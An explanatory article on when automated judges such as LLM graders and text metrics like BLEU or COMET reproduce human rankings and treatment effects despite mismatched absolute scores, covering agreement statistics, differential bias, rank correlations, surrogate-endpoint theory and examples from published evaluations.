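# Trend replication as a test of automated judges whose scores differ from human ratings

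## What it means for an automated judge to match human trends but not human scores

An automated judge is any procedure that scores a computer system's output without a person reading it. It may be a language model that grades answers against a rubric, a suite of tests that a program passes or fails, or a text metric such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Developers use these judges largely because human rating is slow. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that a person needs roughly 24 to 36 minutes to evaluate one customer-service conversation.

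An automated judge's scores are often well above or below the ratings that people give to the same outputs. Users commonly argue that this does little harm because the judge still ranks systems as people do, or still shows that a change helped. Their argument relies on a criterion called trend replication, under which a judge is acceptable for comparisons if its scores follow the same pattern across systems as the human reference (people's ratings, votes or decisions), even if the absolute values differ.

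A "system" here is anything evaluators compare, such as a model, a search engine, a training method or a condition in an experiment. The level of a score is its absolute value, such as a 60% pass rate. The offset is the judge's mean score for a system minus the human mean for that system. If the offset differs between systems, the judge has a differential bias.

### Why the levels differ

The simplest cause is a difference in leniency. School examiners have long known that two raters can put essays in much the same order while one of them marks everything lower, and language models differ in the same way. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. Yet the correlation with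 human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve, so correlation alone would not have revealed the 219-point spread. The human scores came from essay-correction websites with no record of who marked what, so the models' differences from the human scores are less certain than their differences from each other.

Automated judges also use the rating scale differently from humans. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges' scores cluster near the top and produce many ties. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models favour the middle of the scale over its extremes. Either habit makes the gap between judge and human scores depend on the quality of the output. Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Part of that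 pattern is a statistical artefact, since a group of essays picked for low human scores will include some that the human marked too harshly. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays, each with two independent human raters. The judges' scores were still compressed into a narrower range than the human scores on two sets, but the effect disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth.

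The most troublesome cause of a score gap is that the judge and the human raters may apply different criteria. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language models' verbosity ratings correlate at 0.87 with answer length, against 0.44 for human ratings, which suggests the models were largely measuring length. In the voice-agent study, human scores on two safety metrics for telecom conversations were three to six times those given by the judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Singh and colleagues trace part of the gap to conversations in which the safe action was to hand the customer over to a human agent. Because the judges sometimes credited the handover and sometimes marked it down as an unfinished task, adding a constant to their scores would not correct the problem.

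### Agreement on items, on systems and on levels

Item-level agreement is how often the judge and humans give the same verdict on an output. The raw percentage overstates how well the judge matches humans, because two raters who never looked at the outputs would still agree some of the time, just as two people tossing fair coins agree on about half of their tosses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

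Suppose a judge and a person each pass 80% of answers, and they give the same verdict on 84% of all answers. If both passed answers at random at that rate, they would agree on 68%. Their agreement is 16 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.5. The correction can be large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, has a kappa of about 0.48.

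System-level agreement is how closely the judge's scores or ranking of whole systems match the human ones. A judge can agree poorly with humans on single outputs but well on whole systems, since errors on single outputs may cancel in an average. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared nine systems. Their median kappa against human votes was only 0.217, but their Kendall's tau ranged from 0.167 to 0.889. Tau is the number of system pairs that the judge and humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order (discordant pairs), divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings.

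A judge that is always too strict by the same amount can correlate highly with human graders even though its scores are far from theirs. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports the average size of the judge's errors alongside the correlations. It also reports kappa for the pass/fail decision, where a high correlation does not guarantee agreement.

Some disagreements about scores, though, reflect different rankings of the answers and not only different uses of the scale. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured how well three judges agreed on absolute scores and on the order of the answers. The two figures were nearly identical, so where the judges agreed poorly on scores, they also agreed poorly on which answers were better.

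### The criterion and the trends it covers

An automated judge replicates the human trend between two systems, A and B, if J(A) − J(B) has the same sign as H(A) − H(B), where J is the mean judge score and H is the mean human score. The criterion does not restrict the offset, J(A) − H(A). With more than two systems, evaluators require the signs to match for every pair, or only for most pairs. A stricter version also requires the differences to be the same size, and people who use trend replication do not always say which version they mean.

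The trend may be a ranking of systems, as on a leaderboard, or the effect of a treatment, where evaluators score outputs produced with and without some change. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports a case where the weak version of the criterion holds and the strict one fails. A decompiler turns a finished program back into rough source code, and in this study the treatment was having a language model tidy that code. One human rater, blind to the hypotheses, and one language-model judge scored the same 20 pairs. Both preferred the tidied code in 18 to 20 of them, but the human rated the improvement in usefulness at 1.25 points and the judge rated it 2.8 times as large. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the raw decompiler output, and with only one human rater, it is impossible to tell which of the two misjudged it.

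The last kind of trend is a change over time, such as a product's progress across versions or students' progress from year to year. Measuring this kind of trend also requires keeping the same judge throughout. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. A school that made the same change between two cohorts would have recorded a large drop in scores even if both cohorts wrote equally well.

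Claims of trend replication sometimes rest on thin evidence. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) concludes that its judge captured "broad directional trends" in the human ratings, though not their magnitude. It bases this on a Spearman correlation of 0.60 across five models (Spearman correlation measures how well two orderings match, with 1 meaning they are identical). With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

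Singh and colleagues make a similar claim about metrics instead of systems. They find that the qualities on which people score agents high also get high scores from the judges, and they interpret the gap between the scores as a difference in calibration. For retail conversations, the correlations across ten metrics were 0.91 and 0.94. Much of that strength comes from one metric, a count of turns, whose values are far higher than the others. Without it, their published scores for GPT-4.1 give a correlation of about 0.70. In telecom, GPT-4.1 reached only 0.30 even with that metric included, and Singh and colleagues conclude that this judge differs from people about what counts as strong and weak. Because these correlations compare metrics, not systems, even a perfect one would be little evidence that the judge can choose between two voice agents.

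### GENIUS: two judges, nearly one ranking

*GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve image generators on 510 tasks whose rules exist only in the prompt, such as a plain blue square meaning "remove this object". Gemini 3 Pro graded each image for compliance with the rule, visual consistency and aesthetic quality, and the researchers then repeated the grading with an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen gave every generator a lower overall score, but the researchers report that the rankings "remain identical" and infer that the gaps between generators are real and not the product of one judge.

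An appendix to the same paper more accurately describes the order as "largely consistent". The overall scores below include Bagel, an open generator, with and without the researchers' proposed modification.

| Generator | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 57.19 | 48.35 | −8.84 |
| Bagel, modified | 32.92 | 23.91 | −9.01 |
| Qwen-Image | 30.58 | 25.67 | −4.91 |
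| Bagel | 26.74 | 18.97 | −7.77 |
| GLM-Image | 24.71 | 17.45 | −7.26 |
| SeeDream 4.0 | 21.26 | 17.74 | −3.52 |
| NextStep-1 | 10.44 | 9.90 | −0.54 |

GLM-Image leads SeeDream 4.0 by about 3.5 points under Gemini but trails it slightly under Qwen, because switching from Gemini to Qwen lowers GLM-Image's score more than twice as much as SeeDream 4.0's. This is the only reversal among the 66 pairs of original generators, so the two judges' rankings match very well. The modified Bagel and Qwen-Image also swap order between the judges. The modification raises the score under both judges, by 6.18 points under Gemini and 4.94 under Qwen.

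These results compare two automated judges, so they show that the ranking hardly depends on which of the two models does the grading, but not whether people would rank the generators the same way. An and colleagues also had five experts rate 100 images, and the experts' ratings correlated at about 0.96 with Gemini's. This is strong evidence that Gemini agrees with people on individual images. But the images came from only two generators, Nano Banana Pro and Bagel, which are 30 points apart, so they could not be used to test the order of the other ten or the small differences in the middle of the table.

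### Two local judges that fail on both counts

Two automated judges can agree with each other more than either agrees with people. Tiwari (2026) found this in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* with LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models small enough to run locally. The models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. The models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at 0.28 and 0.34 with the human average.

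Both judges scored the answers higher than the human raters did, LLaMA by 23.04 points on average and Qwen by 9.54. They also ordered the answers differently, and their Spearman correlations with the human ratings were only 0.258 and 0.303. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain this, because the nine people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The judges were also very consistent. LLaMA gave exactly the same score in three repeated gradings for 97.3% of the answers, so averaging more runs would have left it about as far from the human ratings.

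The judges failed to rank individual answers as humans did. They might still be able to tell a good model from a poor one, but Tiwari's data can't show whether they can, because every answer came from a single model, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

### Which decisions need order and which need levels

Suppose that people find 60% of model A's answers safe and 50% of model B's, while an automated judge rates 80% and 70% safe. A developer who only wants the safer model will correctly pick A. But a developer who announces that 80% of A's answers are safe will overstate the human figure by 20 points, and one who releases any model above 75% will release A, which would have failed that test on human ratings. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for face ratings in psychology, noting that picking the highest- and lowest-rated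 faces requires raters to agree on order, whereas selecting faces above a preset score requires them to agree on the scores themselves.

A judge whose correlation with human scores looks ordinary can still do a lot of harm when a threshold is applied to its scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Nova Lite's correlation with the human scores was 0.47, not far below the 0.56 of the best judge that Sunkavalli tested.

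Some decisions require a judge to get the differences between models' scores right as well as their order, even if the scores themselves are off. Whether a better model is worth twice the price depends on how much better it is, so a judge that exaggerates the difference, as the one for decompiled code may have done, could lead to a bad purchase even if it ranks the models correctly. Developers can sometimes avoid relying on absolute scores by comparing versions instead. Rather than requiring 95% safe answers, they can require a new version to score no lower than the one already in use, with the same judge grading both. This rule depends on the old version having been safe enough, which someone has to establish by other means.

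## Why a judge's errors can leave a comparison intact or reverse it

Because a judge's mean score is the human mean plus the offset, the gap that the judge reports between systems A and B has two parts:

J(A) − J(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [offset of A − offset of B]

The first bracket is the human gap, and the second is the judge's distortion of that gap. The judge picks the wrong winner when the distortion has the opposite sign to the human gap and is larger in magnitude.

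A judge that marks every answer 10 points too low has the same offset for every system, so the distortion is zero and the gaps between systems stay the same. If the judge instead gives each answer 20 points plus half its human score, two systems with human means of 60 and 40 get 50 and 40. The offsets are −10 and 0, which is a differential bias, but the order is unchanged and the gap is halved. Any straight-line rule that slopes upwards preserves the order, because the average of the judge's scores follows the same line as the average of the human scores.

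### Why a higher score for every better answer is not enough

Few judges' scores rise in a straight line with human ratings, since many judges bunch their scores near the top or the middle of the scale. A judge that gives the higher score whenever people do will rank single answers in the same order as people, but it may still rank average scores differently.

Suppose people score system A's two answers 3 and 3, and system B's 1 and 4. A has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. The judge gives a 4 to answers that people score 1, a 5 to those they score 3, and a 9 to those they score 4. It ranks the individual answers in the same order as people do, but A now averages 5 and B averages 6.5. The comparison reverses because the judge shrinks the two-point gap between 1 and 3 to one point and widens the one-point gap between 3 and 4 to four points, so B's excellent answer outweighs its bad one.

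A rule that rises with the human score can put B ahead only if B has a larger share of answers than A at or above some point on the human scale, as B does here at 4.

Pass/fail verdicts avoid the problem, because any rule that applies to only two values is a straight line. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for judges that make the same pattern of errors on every system and do better than chance. Such a judge's scores determine the true ranking when there are two score levels, but with three or more they may be consistent with several rankings, however many answers the judge grades. When Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about judge quality on real benchmarks, the rankings were stable on some, including GPQA's science questions, but not on Omni-MATH's mathematics problems.

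### Pass/fail verdicts: five systems and one judge

Two rates describe the errors of a pass/fail judge. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, where a good answer is one that people pass. Specificity (Sp) is the share of bad answers that the judge fails. If people pass a share p of a system's answers, the judge correctly passes Se × p of the total and wrongly passes (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Adding the two gives the judge's pass rate, q:

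q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade answers. Anyone who knows Se and Sp can also invert the formula to estimate p.

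The formula is a straight line with slope Se + Sp − 1. If Se and Sp are the same for every system, the judge's expected pass rates put the systems in the same order as the human ratings when Se + Sp is more than 1, and in the reverse order when it is less than 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the slope is zero and every system scores 100%.

The table applies the formula to five systems. In the third column, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for all of them. In the last column, its specificity falls to 0.5, but only for system 4.

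| System | Human pass rate | Judge, same error rates for all | Offset | Judge, lower specificity for system 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 42% | +22 | 42% |
| 2 | 30% | 48% | +18 | 48% |
| 3 | 40% | 54% | +14 | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | +10 | 70% |
| 5 | 60% | 66% | +6 | 66% |

When its error rates are the same for every system, the judge overstates all five systems' true rates but ranks them correctly. Lee and colleagues use the same two error rates and show that this judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. Each 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points, so separating system 4 from system 5 with the same statistical confidence takes about 2.6 times as many answers as with the human verdicts.

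In the last column, the judge passes half of system 4's bad answers, perhaps because they sound confident. System 4's score rises to 70%, above system 5's. Nine of the ten pairs are still in the right order, so Kendall's tau is 0.8, but a developer who picks the top-scoring system would get the wrong one. System 4 overtakes system 5 whenever the judge's specificity for system 4 is below 0.58.

### How small a difference in error rates can matter

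When two systems are close, a much smaller difference in the judge's accuracy is enough to reverse the comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a product change that raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for the old version. If its sensitivity is only 0.87 for the new version and its specificity is the same, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points. One documented cause of such differences is that language models tend to favour their own outputs.

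Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, looked for this problem in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then received various follow-up prompts. An automated pipeline flagged replies for making unsupported claims about the invented subject. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the pipeline had an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of offending replies that were flagged). Despite this high score, the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

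Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched cases. According to the pipeline, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. Under the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed.

This is only moderate evidence about agreement with people, because the reference labels came from another language model. Each prompt had only 48 replies, so chance could explain the range of false-flag rates. The evidence is stronger for the distortion in the matched comparison, which was 7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

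### Noise averages out, differential bias does not

Some of a judge's errors are noise, which affects all systems equally and raises scores as often as it lowers them. Its effect on a system's average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers graded, so grading four times as many answers halves it. Differential bias, which favors some systems over others, does not shrink as the judge grades more answers.

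Suppose the judge grades a separate random sample of answers from each of systems 4 and 5. With equal error rates, it has about an 81% chance of ranking the two correctly from 100 answers each, and more than 99% from 1,000. With the lower specificity for system 4, the chance is about 27% from 100 answers each and 3% from 1,000, because a larger sample makes it less likely that the judge ranks them correctly by luck. Grading the same answers repeatedly does not help either if the judge makes the same mistakes each time, as Tiwari's nearly deterministic judge would.

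*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reports that metrics such as BLEU were unreliable on single sentences but could be reasonable indicators of the quality of whole systems. The distinction helps explain this result. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) treat both human ratings and metrics as estimates of the mean rating a system would get from an unlimited number of human ratings. Human ratings are right on average but vary widely between raters and sentences, while metrics have a bias that never averages out but produce averages that vary much less. Over thousands of sentences the random errors nearly vanish, and a metric will identify the better system as long as its bias is smaller than the gap between the systems.

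Wei and Jia tested this on 1,324 pairs of systems from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, resampling the data to separate the sources of error. BERTScore, a metric that uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, ranked the two systems differently from human raters in 10.2% of pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of that, and variation between test sets for 1.3. Averaged over all pairs, BERTScore was about as accurate as collecting 600 human ratings per system.

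Metrics did much worse on summaries. ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, differed from human judgments on 29.6% of 136 pairs. Almost all of that disagreement came from bias, so a larger test set would hardly have helped.

Noise in the human ratings matters too, because it can make a sound judge look wrong. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a 1-point difference on WMT's 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 ratings, even if the annotators make no random errors. The five best Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart. When a judge and a modest human study disagree about two systems that close, the human study may have ranked them wrongly. This seems to have happened at WMT in 2020, when most metrics disagreed with the human evaluation of one pair of systems and a second human evaluation supported the metrics.

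The analysis assumes that WMT's human ratings, many of them from crowdworkers, are right on average. Professional linguists notice different faults than crowdworkers do and can score systems differently. A metric's measured bias therefore depends partly on who gave the reference ratings.

### Near-perfect agreement on answers, wrong winner

A judge can also agree with people on almost every answer and still choose the wrong system, which is the converse of Wei and Jia's finding. Suppose people pass 52 of system A's 100 answers and 50 of system B's. The judge gives the same verdicts, except that it passes three of the answers from B that people failed. It agrees with people on 197 of 200 answers, or 98.5%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.97. But it passes 53 of B's answers and 52 of A's, so it ranks B above A.

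A much less accurate judge could get this comparison right. Suppose it errs on 20 answers from each system, wrongly passing 10 and wrongly failing 10. It agrees with people on only 80% of the answers, but the errors cancel, so the totals are still 52 and 50.

Item-level agreement offers a weak guarantee that a judge will pick the better of two systems. The judge's errors can change the gap between the systems' scores by at most the sum of its error rates on them. If it misjudges 10% of each system's answers, agreement alone guarantees the right winner only when the true gap is above 20 percentage points. For smaller gaps, an evaluator also needs to know how often the errors raise or lower each system's score.

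### Why agreement falls among similar systems

The same judge can correlate well with people on one set of systems and poorly on another, even if its errors are equally large on both. Let s_h be the standard deviation of true quality across the systems, and s_b the standard deviation of the judge's offsets. If the offsets are independent of quality, the variance of the judge's scores is s_h² + s_b², and their covariance with true quality is s_h². The system-level correlation is then

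r = s_h / √(s_h² + s_b²)

With s_b = 3 points, the correlation is 0.96 when s_h is 10 points and 0.71 when it is 3. The judge's offsets are the same size in both cases, but the systems are closer together in the second, so the offsets disturb their order more.

If the offsets follow a normal distribution with s_b = 3, the judge reverses about 1% of pairs whose true gap is 10 points, 24% of pairs 3 points apart and 41% of pairs 1 point apart. A correlation of 0.96 across a wide range of scores is therefore little evidence that the judge has ordered two close scores correctly.

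*GAUGE* (2026) compared judges' rankings of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users with a reference ranking based on an automatic check of task success, not human ratings. The rank correlations were between 0.84 and 0.94 across the full range of agents, but between 0.25 and 0.51 among the top eleven, where none was statistically significant. The two most capable judges did no better among those eleven than an older judge did, so a stronger model may not solve the problem. With only eleven agents, though, a correlation of 0.51 could still reflect some real ability to rank them.

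Published research often compares systems that are this close. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that the average claimed improvement was 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. When they considered only pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE's order and the human order was close to zero.

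Part of that result may come from noise in the human ratings, which covered only 100 summaries per system. Deutsch and colleagues found that the human rankings changed noticeably when they resampled those summaries. Noise lowers an observed correlation through much the same algebra as the formula above. In Schultzberg's example, the true squared correlation is 0.6, but only 80% of the variance in one set of measurements and 50% in the other is real, so the observed squared correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.24.

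The formula can also underestimate how well a judge compares similar systems, because they often share faults. If a judge overrates two versions of one model by the same amount, the offsets cancel. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) describes a WMT task in which every team trained the same translation model with different settings. Human and metric scores lay much closer to a single line in that task than for mixed systems. The correlation depends on the ratio of s_h to s_b, so it falls among similar systems only if the differences in their quality shrink faster than the differences in their offsets.

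### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades. A clinical trial may need years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure something they can observe sooner, such as tumour size or blood pressure. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) defines a surrogate endpoint as a measure that is faster, cheaper or less invasive to obtain than the true health outcome, and that researchers use to infer a treatment's effect on that outcome. An automated judge's score is a surrogate for human ratings in the same way, with each answer corresponding to a patient and each comparison of two systems to a trial.

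Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, credits the first formal definition of a surrogate outcome to Ross Prentice, who published it in 1989. Prentice's best-known criterion requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict that outcome. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that single trials usually lacked the statistical power to verify this, which led Marc Buyse and colleagues to combine data from several trials.

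Data from many trials let researchers separate two kinds of association between a surrogate, such as a biomarker, and the outcome it stands in for. In an individual-level association, patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, which corresponds to item-level agreement. In a trial-level association, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, which corresponds to trend replication. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug on its surrogate results needs the trial-level association, which can be absent even when a biomarker predicts survival well among patients.

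In a notorious example from medicine, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart-attack patients, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but a later trial showed that the drugs increased deaths.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) calls this kind of result the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. The paper showed that surrogates meeting the established criteria could still produce the paradox. According to *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017), those criteria included the ones from Buyse and colleagues.

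The example with four human scores is a small case of the paradox. Replacing system A with system B raises the average judge score from 5 to 6.5 but lowers the average human score from 3 to 2.5, even though higher judge scores always go with higher human scores. Prentice's best-known criterion also holds, because an answer's judge score determines its human score whichever system wrote it.

The paradox can also arise when something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* says that Prentice's model leaves out this possibility. With automated judges, the effort put into an answer could influence both the judge's score and the human rating. Suppose carefully prepared answers tend to be both longer and better, and a judge rewards length. The judge will agree with people on ordinary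 answers. But if a developer pads the answers without improving them, the judge's scores will rise while human ratings stay flat or fall.

Schultzberg applies the medical distinction to changes in software products, where the true outcome is user behaviour in a randomised experiment, and proves that neither kind of association implies the other. Prentice's conditions can hold within every experiment while the effects measured with the judge don't predict the effects on users. The two effects can also be equal in every experiment even though Prentice's conditions fail in all of them. A developer who wants to rely on a judge therefore needs a record of past changes with both the judge's result and the real one.

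Those past changes also have to resemble the next one. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change and makes the judge's effects unrelated to the true effects within each. Average effects on both measures are low in one class and high in the other. Pooling the classes produces a squared correlation of 0.81, all of it from the difference between them. Validating a judge on models of widely different ability carries the same risk if a developer uses it to assess small edits to one model.

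Schultzberg ran a test on real data from 183 headline experiments at the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the true outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Even after a correction for noise, changes in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. Noisy ratings do not explain this weak relationship, because an estimated 93% of the variance in the measured rating changes was real. The judge was rating clarity, and people do not necessarily click on clear headlines.

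## How trend agreement is tested

The weak version of trend replication concerns only the sign of a gap, while the strict version also concerns its size. Several claims fall between these two, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | What has to match | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Which of two systems is better | Confidence intervals for both gaps |
| Same ranking | The order of every pair | Kendall's tau or pairwise accuracy |
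| Same significant conclusions | Which gaps are too large to be chance | Significance tests on both sets of scores, compared pair by pair |
| Proportional gaps | The gaps, up to one common factor | Pearson correlation and a straight-line fit |
| Equal gaps | The gaps themselves | Test for differential bias, with a stated margin |

Equal gaps are also proportional, and proportional gaps guarantee the same ranking. But equal gaps don't guarantee agreement on significance, which depends on sample size as well as on the judge. The same 1-point gap may be significant when a judge grades 10,000 answers but not in a study with 200 human ratings.

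One past comparison between two systems gives a developer very little evidence that the judge is usually right, because a coin toss would match the human preference half the time.

### Three correlation coefficients

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If h and j are the human and judge means for each system, and h̄ and j̄ are the averages of those means, then

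r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(j − j̄)²]

It equals 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a line that slopes upwards, however steep or high the line is.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks, then

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Written as a formula, with C concordant and D discordant pairs, Kendall's tau is

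tau = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

In the five-system example, the judge with lower specificity for system 4 swaps the top two systems. Their ranks each differ by 1 and the rest match, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, and Pearson's r is 0.94.

All three numbers describe the same mistake, so a rho from one study can't be compared with a tau from another. Tau is the easiest to interpret because it equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order in both rankings (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008, *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*). The share of pairs in opposite orders is therefore (1 − tau)/2, which is 10% for a tau of 0.8 and 25% for a tau of 0.5.

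Rho squares the rank differences, so it penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. If a judge moved the worst of the five systems to the top and left the others in order, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0.

Pearson's r can show that the judge's gaps between systems are proportional to the human gaps, but the scaling factor has to come from a fitted line. If error rates are equal for all five systems, for instance, r is 1 even though the judge shrinks every gap by 40%. With real data, noise in the human means flattens the fitted slope, so a judge with perfectly accurate gaps can appear to compress them.

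### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

Tau treats a swap between the two best systems and a swap between the two worst as equally serious, but a developer choosing a system to release cares mostly about the top. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore proposed tau-AP, which checks whether each system in the judge's list is in the right order relative to the systems above it:

tau-AP = [2/(n − 1)] × Σ [C(i)/(i − 1)] − 1

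The sum runs from the judge's second-placed system to its last. C(i) is the number of systems that both the judge and people rank above the system at position i.

In the five-system example, the judge's second-placed system has only one system above it, and the two are in the wrong order, so its fraction is 0. The other three fractions are 1. Tau-AP is therefore (2/4) × 3 − 1, or 0.5, well below the tau of 0.8. If the judge had swapped the bottom two systems instead, tau would still be 0.8 but tau-AP would be 0.875. When errors are equally likely throughout the list, tau and tau-AP have the same expected value, so a tau-AP much lower than tau suggests that the errors are concentrated at the top.

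Yilmaz and colleagues compared two rankings of the search systems in TREC 8, one round of an annual evaluation. One was the official ranking, and the other was based on far fewer relevance judgements, which covered only the first document each system returned. Tau was 0.733 over all systems and 0.955 among the ten worst, but −0.378 among the ten best, where 31 of the 45 pairs were in the wrong order. When the judgements covered the first six documents, overall tau rose to 0.898, almost the 0.9 that search researchers conventionally accept, but tau among the ten best was only 0.156.

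Rank-biased overlap is another top-weighted measure. It calculates the share of systems that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then takes a weighted average of these shares, with each weight being p times the one before. In the five-system example, the lists have different top systems but contain the same systems at every greater depth. Only the first share is 0, and its weight is 1 − p, so the overlap equals whatever value of p the evaluator chose. An overlap score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports p and chose it in advance. The measure's main advantage is that it works on lists that share only some of their systems, such as two published top tens.

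### Outlying systems in machine translation

Researchers developed many of these tests for machine translation, because the WMT competition has compared automatic metrics with human ratings since 2007. Its organisers originally used Spearman's rho, which heavily penalised metrics for reordering systems of nearly equal quality, and replaced it with Pearson's r in 2014.

Pearson's r has the opposite weakness, since one system far from the rest can determine its value. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined the 22 English-to-German systems from 2019, two of which were outliers, in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original sentence instead of a reference translation, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all 22 systems and −0.01 without the outliers. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. Mathur and colleagues also repeatedly drew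 ten of the 22 systems at random, and every metric's correlation was above 0.97 when the draw included the most extreme outlier.

To find outliers, they measured each system's distance from the median human score and divided it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They removed systems for which the result was above 2.5. This method is safer than using the mean and standard deviation, which outliers would distort. They used only the human scores because a system whose metric score is far out of line with its human score may reveal the kind of error that the test is meant to find.

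Removing outliers can also hide a serious failure. In English-to-Russian translation, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a system that people rated far below the others. Its correlation with human ratings was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 with it removed. Reporting only the second figure would leave out the metric's worst mistake, so both figures belong in the results.

### Pairwise accuracy

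Developers usually compare two systems at a time, so Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, measured how often the system with the higher metric score was also the one people rated higher. This measure, pairwise accuracy, is the fraction of system pairs in which the metric and human score differences have the same sign. For all the pairs in one ranking without ties, it equals (1 + tau)/2, where tau is Kendall's rank correlation.

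Accuracy has a practical advantage when the data cover many languages. Kocmi and colleagues found that scores from several metrics, including COMET, which is trained on human ratings, fell in different ranges for different language pairs. Pooling the raw gaps into one correlation would mix those ranges, but accuracy uses only the sign of each gap, which means the same thing in every range.

The data consisted of 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems that Microsoft had evaluated. Paid bilingual raters scored the same sentences from every system in a comparison, so no system benefited from easier text.

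| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human gap significant at 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
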